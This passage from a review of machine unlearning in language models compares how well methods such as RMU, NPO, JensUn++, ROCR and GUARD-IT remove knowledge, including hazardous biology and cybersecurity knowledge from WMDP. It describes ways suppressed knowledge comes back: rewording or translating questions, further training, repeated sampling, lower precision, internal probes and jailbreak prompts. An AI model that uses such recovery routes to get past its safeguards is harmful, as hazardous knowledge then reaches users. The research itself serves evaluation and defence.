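The next table shows the results of the same adjustment on Llama 3. Each cell gives values before and after the change that most raised overall accuracy. The figures for general biology are averages over subjects, so the calculated shares are approximate.

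| Test and method | Class of change | Correct | Answered | Correct when answered | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General biology, LLMU | Added examples | 11.7% → 39.6% | 20% → 62% | 57.2% → 64.3% | 32% → 49% |
| General biology, RMU | Added examples | 13.6% → 37.6% | 40% → 89% | 34.2% → 42.4% | 29% → 40% |
| WMDP biology, LLMU | Translation | 3.0% → 37.4% | 5% → 77% | 59.4% → 48.6% | 27% → 43% |
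| WMDP biology, RMU | Added examples | 10.8% → 21.3% | 36% → 70% | 29.6% → 30.4% | 27% → 29% |
| WMDP cybersecurity, LLMU | Translation | 1.0% → 17.8% | 2% → 38% | 51.4% → 46.8% | 26% → 33% |
| WMDP cybersecurity, RMU | Plainer vocabulary | 6.0% → 16.4% | 18% → 60% | 33.6% → 27.4% | 27% → 26% |

The original model scored 69.6% on general biology, 71.0% on WMDP biology and 46.6% on WMDP cybersecurity.

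The largest increase that Doshi and Stickland report is 1,750%, for LLMU on cybersecurity. Accuracy rose from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still below the guessing baseline. But the model had kept some knowledge, since after translation it answered about 38% of the questions and got 46.8% of those right, well above chance. It may have answered mainly the easier questions, so it had not necessarily kept all its knowledge. The adjusted score rose by only about eight percentage points.

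General biology is a clearer case. After LLMU, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 39.6%, which is above the baseline, when five answered chemistry questions preceded the biology question. The examples mostly got the model to answer, and when it did, it was usually right. LLMU had evidently suppressed answers that the model could still give, but because the biology question was not reworded, this result is not evidence that the forgetting depended on particular terms.

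Doshi and Stickland give figures for plainer vocabulary only where it was the most effective change, which was in one combination of model, method and test. In that case, the RMU model answered more than three times as many cybersecurity questions, but its accuracy on those answers dropped to 27.4%, little better than guessing, and the adjusted score hardly changed.

This result fits Doshi and Stickland's suspicion that technical words make an unlearned model stop answering. It also resembles the tests by Peleg and colleagues, in which the capitalised word "Challenger" disrupted an RMU model. However, plain language got the model to answer without bringing back correct answers, so there is little sign here that it restored the hazardous knowledge.

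On WMDP, RMU held up better than LLMU when scores were adjusted for guessing. Llama's adjusted scores stayed within about two points after RMU but rose by about 16 and 8 points after LLMU. LLMU also did more damage to general performance. Llama's accuracy across MMLU fell from 65.1% to 51.2% after LLMU was used to unlearn WMDP biology. Doshi and Stickland conclude more broadly that neither method truly removes the information, a conclusion that rests largely on a separate experiment with further training.

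Their results don't include the original models' scores on the changed questions, so a low score after translation may partly reflect weak skills in the other language. They also include only the most effective change in each case, judged by overall accuracy. Another change could have produced fewer answers but more accurate ones.

Taking the best score from many changes can also inflate the result slightly. If a model answered all 1,273 WMDP biology questions at random under 42 independent changes, its highest score would typically be nearly 28%. LLMU's 37.4% is too high to be explained this way, but Zephyr's best score on WMDP biology after RMU, 29.3%, is only a little above what random answering would produce.

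### What the model writes

In 2025, Fan and colleagues examined the answer format more closely by applying 12 unlearning methods to Llama 3 and comparing two scores on WMDP's biology questions. The first score was based on the most probable answer letter. For the second, the model wrote a reply and another model judged whether the correct answer followed from it.

The second test is labelled open-ended, but the model saw the four options, and two worked examples showed it how to reply with one of them. The test therefore measures whether a model can write the correct option, not whether it would produce the information without seeing it first.

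NPO and RMU scored almost the same on the first measure, at 28% and 27%, but their written replies could differ greatly. NPO made all four letters very improbable, and the tokens it made most probable were meaningless. RMU kept the letters' scores in roughly their original range but changed their order. NPO also did more damage elsewhere, with an MMLU accuracy of 46% compared with 60% for RMU. A low score for NPO's written replies is therefore partly due to general damage to the model.

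Multiple-choice tests can also make a method look worse than its written replies would. Fan and colleagues found that methods that train refusals did poorly on multiple choice, but their scores on written replies varied much more, with DPO scoring best among them. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' results on refusal training. DPO may only be suppressing answers effectively, since a refusal counts as success on the written test.

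Feng and colleagues showed that the scoring method can even reverse a comparison with the original model. They took the first 100 questions from each WMDP subject and measured how often a short addition to the prompt was enough to produce the correct answer. They defined a correct answer in three ways:

- the correct letter was more probable than the other three letters
- the correct letter was more probable than any other token in the vocabulary
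- the model wrote out the text of the correct answer

RMU and NPO were only slightly better than no unlearning by the first definition, but both seemed to have removed a great deal by the second. By the third, RMU still reduced the success rate on biology and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to raise it above the original model's, which the second definition alone would not have shown.

The difference between the first two definitions fits what Fan and colleagues found inside the NPO model. If unlearning makes all four letters improbable, the correct one may still be more probable than the other three but less probable than thousands of unrelated tokens. Such a model rarely gives a valid answer, but the relative probabilities it assigns to the four letters can still reflect some of the knowledge.

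Wrong answers, refusals and replies with no valid answer all lower accuracy, but only wrong answers resemble the behaviour of a model that never learned the material and has to guess. An evaluation of a hazardous subject is therefore easier to interpret if it counts the three separately.

### Testing a synonym on its own

None of the three studies, by Doshi and Stickland, Fan and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues, replaced one technical term with an exact synonym and left the rest of the question unchanged. Doshi and Stickland's plain-language questions come closest. They simplified only the question in one version and both the question and the answers in the other, but they report a figure only for the second.

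Rewriting a question in plain language also differs from replacing a term with its synonym. The rewrite might replace "aspirin" with the broader term "painkiller", which could make more than one answer correct. It may also lengthen the question or explain something the original left unsaid. Any of these differences could change accuracy.

Testing the effect of a synonym alone would require pairs of questions that differ in one term, and a control in which an ordinary word changes instead, because any edit might affect the model's answers. The following invented results are for a model that has unlearned cardiology, with K calculated as before.

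| Four-option question | Before unlearning | After unlearning | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which blood test helps to confirm a myocardial infarction? | 80% | 30% | 9% |
| Which blood test helps to confirm a heart attack? | 76% | 52% | 53% |
| Which blood test helps to diagnose a myocardial infarction? | 79% | 31% | 11% |

Each row stands for a few hundred questions of the same kind. These results would show that forgetting depends strongly on the technical term, because about half of the above-chance performance remains when "heart attack" replaces "myocardial infarction", while changing an ordinary verb makes almost no difference. If K were about 10% in all three rows, the forgetting would have carried over to the synonym.

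For hazardous subjects, evaluators could build such pairs from WMDP's questions and have specialists confirm that the two terms in each pair mean exactly the same thing. The evaluators could then publish the scores but not the pairs.

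## Whether forgotten knowledge comes back

If a model still gives a fact when a question uses a nickname, and is unlikely to have guessed it, unlearning has left that knowledge in the model. It may also come back in other ways, even under the name used in unlearning. Researchers have looked for it by questioning models after further training, asking the same question repeatedly, and examining models' internal activity.

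If training a model on new text brings back facts that the text doesn't contain, the model must have kept them in its parameters. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train. If asking the same question many times produces a fact, an ordinary user could obtain it, but the evaluator has to rule out lucky guesses. If researchers can read a fact from the model's internal vectors, the model still contains it, though a user may have no way to get it out.

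### Telling recovery from fresh teaching

Further training can raise an unlearned model's test score by restoring access to facts the model had kept or by teaching it those facts again. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who built the BLUR benchmark, therefore require that the new training text not contain the information needed to answer the test questions.

That rule doesn't exclude every kind of teaching, because a model can also learn patterns that the questions share, as Feng and colleagues found with TOFU's invented authors. A stricter test gives the same training to a model that never learned the facts:

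recovery = (U_after − U_before) − (N_after − N_before)

Suppose that further training raises an unlearned model's score on questions about the fictional Robert Ashdown from 10% to 60%, and raises the score of a model that never learned about him from 10% to 15%. Recovery then accounts for about 45 points of the unlearned model's 50-point gain. If both models had reached 60%, the training would have taught them the facts or how to guess the answers.

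### Training on unrelated text

Doshi and Stickland trained their unlearned models further on ordinary web text, after which 11 of their 12 combinations of model, method and test scored within two percentage points of the original model. For example, RMU had lowered Llama 3's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 71.0% to 10.8%, and the further training raised it to 72.0%.

Part of this increase came from the model answering again, because missing answers had counted as wrong. But guessing alone would have scored only about 25%. Always choosing the longest option would not explain the 72% either, since *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that this gets only 46% of these questions right.

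Doshi and Stickland lacked a model that had never learned the material, so they could not measure how much the web text taught. O'Brien and colleagues help fill this gap by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed documents about hazardous biology. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training, with no apparent loss of general ability.

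Further training on unrelated text did not improve the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, disrupts a model's internal activity on hazardous text. So the unrelated text could restore suppressed knowledge even though it did not teach that knowledge to models that lacked it. The models and tests differ from those in Doshi and Stickland's study, but together the two studies are strong evidence that scores return because suppressed knowledge is recovered.

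The filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much training on text about the subject itself as existing safeguards did. They could still use hazardous information when the prompt supplied it. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no defence in the study withstood supplied information combined with further training.

Filtering can also miss aliases. The first stage searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list, so a document that used only everyday equivalents could have passed. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and the low scores suggest this worked for the questions they asked. They did not separately test whether the filtered models answered more questions correctly when the questions used other terms.

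Some unlearned models recover much less. Singh and colleagues made models unlearn 100 historical facts, trained them on text unrelated to either the forget set or the retain set, and then computed the worst-case score over many paraphrases. The original model scored 76%. In the table, the long unlearning run lasted ten times as long as the short one.

| Method | Short run: unlearned | Short run: after further training | Long run: unlearned | Long run: after further training |
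|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 2% | 51% | 0% | 0% |
| NPO | 6% | 8% | 10% | 26% |
| NPO with SAM | 23% | 57% | 15% | 58% |
| JensUn | 0% | 27% | 1% | 8% |

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for parameter settings at which small changes have little effect. Researchers had added it to NPO to resist relearning, but here it did worse than NPO alone.

Longer unlearning made gradient difference and JensUn more resistant to recovery. Singh and colleagues suggest that recovery gets harder as a model moves further from its original state. The zero for gradient difference means little, because the long run ruined the model. When a judge compared its general replies with the original model's, it won only 3% of the comparisons, counting ties as half, while a model of equal quality would win 50%. JensUn won 39%. JensUn's result is more encouraging, although eight of the 100 facts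 were still recoverable and all 100 concern just five events.

### Text closer to the target

BLUR, which also includes questions that mix forgotten and retained material, tests whether the subject of the new text matters. Hu and colleagues trained unlearned models on text related to the target, text on a more distant subject, or meaningless filler. They then measured the word overlap between each model's answers and the original model's, from 0 to 1. These are averages over three unlearning methods:

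| Forgotten material | Unlearned | After related text | After more distant text | After filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| WMDP | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Famous people in RWKU | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

Related text generally brought back the most forgotten knowledge. Hu and colleagues write that the score rose in every case, but in their own figures, filler lowered it for famous people with all three methods. Recovery was partial, with a highest score of 0.49, so these models were still far from repeating the original answers.

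The increases are hard to interpret because they are measured by word overlap. Some of the unlearned models wrote near-gibberish, and further training may have made them more fluent, which would increase the overlap in common words without restoring any facts. Related text may also have taught the models vocabulary that appears in the original answers. Comparison with a model that had never learned the material would help separate these effects. Such a model is easy to build with TOFU, but Hu and colleagues left it out of this experiment because they had difficulty grading how closely a text relates to invented people.

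Doshi and Stickland found complete recovery, which is consistent with these results because their models only had to pick the right option from four, while Hu and colleagues compared whole written answers.

### Recovery without new text

Qian and colleagues tried to recover knowledge without further training. One method sampled five answers and counted a success if any was correct. Another repeated the important words in a question. The last stored the model's parameters with less precision, which developers often do to save memory.

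Lower precision can undo unlearning because unlearning often changes parameters only slightly. Suppose unlearning moves a parameter from 0.537 to 0.541. Rounding to one decimal place makes both values 0.5, so the change disappears.

The recovery rate is the share of successfully forgotten questions that the model answers correctly after one of these changes. The table gives averages over six unlearning methods and three models.

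| Change | Direct questions | Questions with several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Five sampled answers | 46% | 51% |
| Lower precision | 53% | 57% |
| Repeated keywords | 37% | 40% |

Individual recovery rates ranged from 0% to 96%. Multi-step questions had a higher rate than direct questions in 40 of the 54 comparisons, but the average difference was only three to five percentage points. Lowering the model's precision recovered about 80% of the direct answers after gradient ascent and 84% after NPO, compared with 35% after RMU. Lowering precision adds no information about the questions, so the model can't have relearned the answers that way.

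The sampling figures are weaker evidence because allowing five attempts makes a correct answer by chance more likely. Qian and colleagues don't report how often a model never trained on the facts would succeed.

With a method called PALU, at most 4% of the direct answers came back on Llama 3.1 8B, but PALU also halved that model's score on a separate reasoning test. On one of the other models, between 41% and 52% of the direct answers came back after PALU.

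### Repeated answers to one question

Most unlearning tests use greedy decoding, in which the model writes the most probable next token and so gives the same answer every time. Chatbots usually sample instead, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities. A greedy test would miss a forgotten answer that was only the second most probable, but a user might see it on the second or third attempt.

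Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure this risk by the expected score of the most revealing of k sampled answers:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

S_j is a score from 0 to 1 for how fully answer j reveals the forgotten fact. If each answer either reveals the fact or does not, leak@k is the probability that at least one of k answers reveals it. An evaluator can estimate it from n samples, of which c reveal the fact:

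leak@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Suppose an evaluator asks ten times what Robert Ashdown's job was, and two of the answers are "harbour master". Leak@1 is 2/10, or 20%. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten answers, and 56 include neither "harbour master" answer, so leak@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Unlike Singh and colleagues' worst-case score, leak@k uses repeated answers to a single wording.

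Reisizadeh and colleagues, who developed the unlearning method RULE, sampled 200 replies to each question. The table gives results for TOFU's invented authors, as scored by software that checks whether the correct answer follows from the reply.

| Model | leak@1 | leak@8 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
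| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| RULE with gradient difference | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

They conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting, because leakage rises sharply with the number of samples. But leakage also rises for the retrained model, which never saw the facts, and lucky guesses and some scoring software errors probably account for much of that rise. A better measure of NPO's failure is the gap between its leakage and the retrained model's, which grows from 3.7 points with one sample to 12.3 with 128.

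Two of their examples illustrate the difference. One question asks which number will replace bus route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. Even the retrained model produced the answer, 669, within 64 attempts, perhaps because a similar number is an easy guess. Another asks about the field of Ji-Yeon Park, an invented author who writes about leadership. The NPO model first answered "geology", but leadership appeared among its 128 samples. The retrained model's most revealing answer was still "psychology", so this example is much better evidence of remaining knowledge.

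Reisizadeh and colleagues explain how a single unlikely token can bring back a forgotten answer. In one of their examples, unlearning made the model unlikely to start its answer with "1", but when it does, it still becomes confident about the rest of the forgotten answer.

How a chatbot samples tokens also affects the risk. On TOFU, leakage hardly grew when the model could choose only from its most probable tokens. A company can impose that limit on its own chatbot, but someone who downloads the model can remove it.

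During unlearning, RULE samples answers from the current model, adds those that leak the forgotten knowledge to the forget set and continues training. This reduced leakage on TOFU to 4.1% without lowering the model's score on the retain set. The retrained model scores 62.2% on the same leakage measure, so the RULE model doesn't behave like one that never learned the facts. It avoids correct answers that such a model would often reach by chance, which may suit a developer who wants to block an answer. RULE also samples answers only to questions in the forget set, so it doesn't look for leaks under an alias that those questions omit.

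The improvement was smaller on news articles. The most revealing of 128 answers had an average word overlap of 0.68 with the correct answer after RULE with NPO, compared with 0.94 after NPO alone.

### Facts in internal activity

Elon Musk's name appeared in Qwen3-8B's written reasoning, but a model can also hold a fact internally without showing it even there. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (September 2026), by some of the same researchers, examines this possibility. It is a separate work from the paper on correlated facts, which has the same main title.

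They begin with a mathematical argument. A model's last step converts an internal vector h into a score for each token, W·h + b, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. So if there is a direction v for which W·v has the same value for every token, then for any number t:

softmax(W·(h + t·v) + b) = softmax(W·h + b)

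The model could record a forgotten date along v without changing the output. The paper proves a more general result, in which the output depends only slightly on v. This shows that a fact can be hidden from the output without being erased from h, but not that unlearning methods actually hide facts this way.

To test real models, the researchers trained a probe at each layer to produce the forgotten answer from the model's internal vectors. They trained each probe on 80% of the forget questions and tested it on the rest. One question, based on a news article, was when Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered "2004", but a probe near its last layer produced the correct year, 2005.

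The probes recovered more information than the models' answers revealed for nearly all the methods tested on TOFU. They also found hidden information in models unlearned on news articles and WMDP. The WMDP result qualifies Li and colleagues' finding that simple probes did little better than chance after RMU. The new probes, which generate free-form answers instead of choosing an option, recovered substantially more.

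But the paper reports no results from the same probes on a model never trained on the facts. TOFU's forget set has 20 questions about each author, so training a probe on some of them could help it answer test questions about the same author. Some of the probe's correct answers may therefore come from its own training, and the results don't show how much of the information remained in the unlearned model.

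The paper's proposed remedy, probe-adversarial representation suppression (PARS), trains probes to extract the forgotten material and trains the model to make them fail:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain − β · L_probe

L_probe is the average loss of the best probes at several layers, and α and β are weights that the developer chooses. Because of the minus sign, the total loss falls when the probes do badly. In the stag-party example, the probe no longer found the year.

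The measured gains from PARS are moderate. The researchers trained each unlearned model further on part of its forget set and tested how closely it could continue the news articles. PARS scored 26.8 out of 100, compared with 41.3 for NPO with SAM and 39.5 for the next-best method. On questions about the articles, PARS scored 45.3 and the other methods between 49.5 and 57.1. On TOFU, PARS and NPO tied at 20.4 after further training. The paper's text gives reductions of 61% and 19% relative to NPO with SAM on the news tests, but the reported scores work out to 35% and 10%. PARS also takes two to three times as long to train as NPO.

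This relearning test used text from the forget set, so it measured new learning as well as recovery. After the further training, models from two of the other methods continued the articles better than the original model had, which recovery alone is unlikely to explain. PARS may have removed more of the knowledge, or it may have made the model slower to relearn the articles.

### Relearning under another name

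None of these studies tests whether relearning about a target under one name restores knowledge under its other names. Singh and colleagues vary the wording of their questions after further training, but not the names. Qian and colleagues include questions that use aliases, but they report recovery only for all their multi-step questions combined. None of their recovery methods involves further training.

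A fair test would need an original model that could correctly answer questions about the same facts under both names. The new training text would use only one of the names and leave out the tested facts. It would also not state that the two names belong to the same person, since that would teach the model the link. The evaluator would give the same training to a model that had never learned about the person, and report the scores under each name separately.

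## What helps forgetting carry over, and what it costs

If the training questions all share one name or format, a model can meet most unlearning objectives by responding only to that name or format. The most direct remedy is to vary the questions. Researchers have also tried changing how the model refuses, how it represents a name, and which questions it still answers as before. Each remedy can still miss some wordings of a question about the target, or damage answers to other questions that only share a word or subject with the target.

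### More varied training questions

*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work that removing everything a model knows about one person or thing depends heavily on the quality of the forget set. Peleg and colleagues measured how much a better training set helps. They applied the same unlearning methods to the Challenger disaster twice, first with only direct questions and then with SUITE's full training set, which adds reverse questions and more varied retain questions. Neither set contained indirect questions, which leave out the shuttle's name.

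The table gives the percentage of the 25 facts that remained recoverable and the percentage of SUITE's retain questions that the model answered correctly. In each cell, the first figure is for training on direct questions and the second is for training on SUITE.

| Method | Recoverable by any wording | Recoverable by direct or indirect questions | Retain questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 92 | 51.1 |
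| Gradient difference | 16 → 4 | 12 → 4 | 23.8 → 45.2 |
| JensUn | 12 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 45.7 → 49.1 |
| NPO | 96 → 12 | 28 → 12 | 40.8 → 39.8 |
| PDU | 92 → 36 | 24 → 20 | 39.5 → 46.8 |
| RMU | 100 → 100 | 80 → 68 | 46.9 → 49.8 |

NPO and PDU improved most on reverse questions, the kind that SUITE had added to the training. The share of facts that reverse questions could recover after NPO fell from 92% to zero. Indirect questions are a better test of whether forgetting carries over, because the models had never trained on them. The improvement on indirect questions was smaller, and for PDU it was one fact.

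The comparison also favours SUITE somewhat. Peleg and colleagues chose each method's settings using scores on all three kinds of question when they trained on SUITE, but only scores on direct questions when they trained on direct questions.

Better settings would probably not have fixed RMU. At the highest learning rate tested, 76% of the facts were still recoverable, and the model's accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 58.0% to 23.5%, about the level of guessing.

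The order of the training questions matters too. Peleg and colleagues paired each retain question with a forget question in the same format. For example, a question about how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart might be paired with one about how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. Because the format is the same, the model has to tell the questions apart by subject. Without this pairing, the share of recoverable facts rose from 4% to 40% for gradient difference, from 12% to 28% for NPO and from 36% to 72% for PDU.

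### Refusing partway through an answer

Peleg and colleagues also developed JensUn++, which trains a model to answer questions about the target with a natural refusal, such as "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." The original JensUn was meant to make models answer "No idea", but they often repeat "No" or write nonsense.

Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to refuse from the first word. If the model happens to start with the real answer instead, it has had no practice in stopping. JensUn++ therefore begins some training answers with a few tokens of the real answer and then switches to the refusal. For a real answer of n tokens, the probability of including the first i of them is:

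π(0) = 1/2

π(i) = (1/2) · (1/i) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), for i from 1 to n

Half the training answers are plain refusals, and short fragments of the real answer are more common than long ones. At every position within a fragment, the model is trained to output the first word of the refusal.

The loss at each position is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities, P, and the target, Q:

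JS(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q)/2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, which can grow without limit, JS always lies between 0 and log 2. Minimizing JS on retain questions keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's. JensUn++ also rescales the forget loss during training so that neither forgetting nor retention dominates.

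When Peleg and colleagues included the answer fragments, none of the Challenger facts were recoverable, compared with 48% without them. Yet even without the fragments, the model had learned the training refusals almost perfectly, with a training loss below 10⁻⁶. A very low loss therefore does not guarantee that forgetting extends to other wordings.

In a broader test, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters unlearned all four SUITE topics in turn. The "closest retain questions" in the table are about the same person or thing but not the forgotten facts, such as who accompanied Steve Jobs to India in 1974.

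| Method | Facts recoverable by any wording | Gibberish in replies to forget questions | All retain questions correct | Closest retain questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95% | 0.4% | 53.2% | 44.0% |
| Gradient difference | 38% | 84.1% | 47.4% | 17.3% |
| JensUn | 14% | 77.2% | 50.0% | 25.3% |
| NPO | 29% | 25.3% | 43.3% | 24.0% |
| PDU | 33% | 79.6% | 51.8% | 30.7% |
| JensUn++ | 3% | 0.0% | 51.6% | 38.7% |

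JensUn++ also left 3% of the facts recoverable in a Ministral model of similar size. Adding French and Spanish questions, role play and other adversarial prompts raised each method's score by at most two percentage points.

These are the best results in the study, but they cover only four topics, and Peleg and colleagues had already used one to choose the settings. When they unlearned all four topics together and then trained the models further on the retain questions, 11% to 23% of the facts were still recoverable, depending on the model. This was less than with any other method.

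### Redirecting a name

Ye and colleagues take a different approach with rank-one concept redirection (ROCR), which makes a model treat one name as another. In their main example, a model that should forget Stephen King processes his name as if it were Donald Trump's. ROCR changes a single matrix in one feed-forward network, the part of a layer that helps to supply a subject's attributes. It has three steps:

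1. Run five sentences containing the target's name through the model, record the activity inside the feed-forward network at the last token of the name, and average it. Call the result k.
2. Record the model's vectors for the target and for the replacement name at the same layer. The difference between them, r, is the change that the edit should make.
3. Alter the network's output matrix so that k produces an output shifted by r, while activity from ordinary text produces the same output as before.

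Ye and colleagues' solution for the third step simplifies to adding this matrix:

Δ = r · (Pk)ᵀ / (1 + kᵀPk)

P is a projection that removes the directions the network uses on ordinary text, which they estimate from 100,000 Wikipedia entries. The edit changes the output for any other activity z by:

Δz = r · (kᵀPz) / (1 + kᵀPk)

If z lies entirely in ordinary directions, Pz is zero and the edit changes nothing. If z is close to k, the model redirects it almost as strongly as the target's name. So the edit should affect "Steven King" or "the King of Horror" only as far as the activity that name produces at that layer overlaps with the activity "Stephen King" produces. Ye and colleagues varied the task format in their ORT benchmark but not the name, so they did not measure this overlap.

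ROCR works best when it edits shallow layers, so a prompt that describes a person without naming them may avoid the edit altogether. When Shah and colleagues asked about the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance, Stephen King appeared in the model only from layer 12 onwards.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, ROCR lowered the probability of the correct answer more than any of the four other methods in every format:

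| Format | Original model | After ROCR | Relative fall with ROCR | Largest fall with another method | Fall for other people with ROCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 46.1% | 13.1% | 71% | 58% | 3% |
| Fill in the blank | 77.5% | 31.3% | 60% | 53% | 8% |
| Multiple choice | 71.5% | 54.0% | 25% | 20% | 3% |
| Spelled-out answer | 42.5% | 30.3% | 29% | 19% | 2% |

The gains were smaller in the two formats where other methods had performed worst. On multiple choice, the model still gave the correct letter a probability of 54%, about twice what guessing would give. ROCR's results were similar on Mistral 7B, but NPO did better there on filling in blanks, with a fall of 55% compared with ROCR's 45%. NPO also did more damage to answers about other people.

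ROCR has the advantage of speed. It took 21 seconds per target, compared with about 13 minutes for NPO and 40 minutes for DPO.

Its main drawback is that the model generates false statements about the target. After the redirection to Trump, the model answered that King's first published novel was *The Art of the Deal* and that his family had settled in Queens when he was 11. Ye and colleagues regard such answers as natural and creative, but a person who asked a company to erase facts about them might well object to having those facts replaced with falsehoods. Brian Hood threatened to sue OpenAI over this kind of error.

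Ye and colleagues also tried redirecting the name to a random vector, which worked slightly less well. Redirecting it to a vector that produces refusals did better on plain questions but was less consistent across formats.

*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) introduces ERUF, a method that also changes how a model represents the target. The paper comes closer to testing other names, using questions on Llama 3.1 8B that leave out the person's usual name or refer to them indirectly. ERUF had the lowest recovery rate of the methods compared. Several of the others stayed close to the original model when the usual name was missing, so their forgetting seemed to depend on the name in this test.

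### Recognising the target before answering

In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) leave the model's parameters unchanged and add a gate called GUARD-IT. A small separate model turns each question into a vector that represents its meaning. The gate compares this vector with the centres of several clusters of forget texts and opens if any similarity reaches a threshold τ, set at 0.55:

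sim(c_j, φ(x)) ≥ τ

Here φ(x) is the vector for question x, and c_j is the centre of cluster j. When the gate opens, the system rotates the language model's internal vector h at one early layer:

h′ = (h − a·v) · ‖h‖ / ‖h − a·v‖

The vector v represents what the matching forget texts have in common, excluding anything they share with the retain set, and a controls the strength of the change. The last factor restores h to its original length, which helps the model keep writing fluently. If the gate stays closed, the model answers normally.

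Turani and colleagues reworded questions about two of TOFU's invented authors and put them to a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The results were identical to those for the original questions on every measure, at every strength. This is unsurprising because the gate uses a small model trained to place paraphrases close together.

The test provides less evidence about aliases. Questions in TOFU usually include the author's name, so a paraphrase that keeps the name keeps the most useful clue. Turani and colleagues also found that a gate that matches words instead of meaning did equally well on questions about these authors. The meaning-based gate would catch a nickname only if its small model placed the nickname near the forget texts, and a general-purpose model may not link an obscure person's nicknames to that person.

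The gate also misses some plainly worded questions. In a test with ten authors, it opened for 86% of the questions it was meant to catch, and for 74% when a jailbreak prompt surrounded them. Missed questions go to a model that still has the information it was meant to forget. Even when the gate is in use, the change to the internal vectors may be too weak to block the answer. An 8-billion-parameter model still correctly stated that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

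GUARD-IT suppresses knowledge without removing it. Turani and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can switch off the gate gets the original model back, so they propose it only for models that a company runs on its own servers. The system must also store vectors derived from the forget texts, which need protection too. Bogen and colleagues raised this difficulty with Spiderman.

In return, the method does little damage to the model's other abilities. It lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, while accuracy on MMLU fell by less than one percentage point.

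### Learning a fact from several wordings

How a model first learns a fact can also affect how well it forgets it. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) tested this in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* by teaching three models facts about invented people. In one version of the training, each fact had a single description, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father," and in the other it had several paraphrases, such as "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry."

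They then unlearned some of the facts with gradient ascent or task vectors and tested those facts with new wordings. Stronger unlearning removes more target facts but also harms other facts, so they tried a range of strengths and plotted retained knowledge against target knowledge. They summarised each curve by the area under it, after adjusting for how much the model knew at the start. An area of 0.5 means the model lost both kinds of knowledge at the same rate, and a larger area means more selective forgetting.

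Wu and colleagues report that learning from paraphrases gave equal or better results in 44 of 48 comparisons. The comparisons are not all independent, because they apply two summary measures to the same 24 settings. The improvement was small, averaging about 0.03 in the adjusted area.

A plausible explanation is that paraphrases teach a model to store a fact in a form that several wordings share. Before unlearning, Llama 2 gave the correct answer in a new wording an average probability of 0.68 after learning from paraphrases and 0.47 after learning from one description. If several wordings do share a stored fact, disrupting it through one of them should affect the others. Wu and colleagues did not look inside the models to check this.

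Krishnan and colleagues found that people who appeared more often in training, in varied wording, were harder to forget. The two results are compatible because a fact can be harder to remove overall but easier to remove without harming related facts.

Wu and colleagues also trained models on short biographies that combined several facts about one person. When they tried to remove only some of the facts, most of the adjusted areas were close to 0.5, so the models lost the other facts roughly as quickly as the targeted ones. Writing each fact as a separate sentence raised the area by 0.09 to 0.14. Developers could use both findings when they prepare their own training texts, but they have little control over how the web describes a person. The experiments also used facts added in a later round of training, so the benefit may differ for facts learned in the original training.

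### Harmless questions that share a word

A method that reacts to a word will also affect harmless uses of it. Peleg and colleagues tested this on the models they had trained on direct questions about the Challenger disaster. They asked the models ten questions containing "Challenger", including which American company makes a muscle car called the Challenger and which letter is the first to appear a second time in the word.

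The RMU model, which had learned to react to the capitalised word "Challenger", produced gibberish on all ten questions. When Peleg and colleagues wrote "challenger" in lower case, the model gave readable answers to all ten, though many were wrong. It correctly named Dodge as the maker of the car.

Among the other methods, JensUn put its trained "No" into six answers with the capitalised word and two with the lower-case one. Gradient difference gave degraded answers for both forms of the word. NPO's answers were usually readable, but two brought up the disaster unprompted. PDU and JensUn++ answered fluently throughout, but PDU had left 92% of the facts about the disaster recoverable.

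Ten questions about one word are a small sample. SUITE's larger set of retain questions shows that models can overreact to other features too. These are the percentages of correct answers from the same models:

| Method | Other facts about the shuttle | Shared words | Shared question form | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44 | 70 | 36 | 86 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 42 | 6 | 64 |
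| JensUn | 0 | 64 | 24 | 88 |
| NPO | 16 | 58 | 26 | 85 |
| PDU | 12 | 64 | 20 | 87 |
| RMU | 0 | 56 | 34 | 84 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 70 | 36 | 87 |

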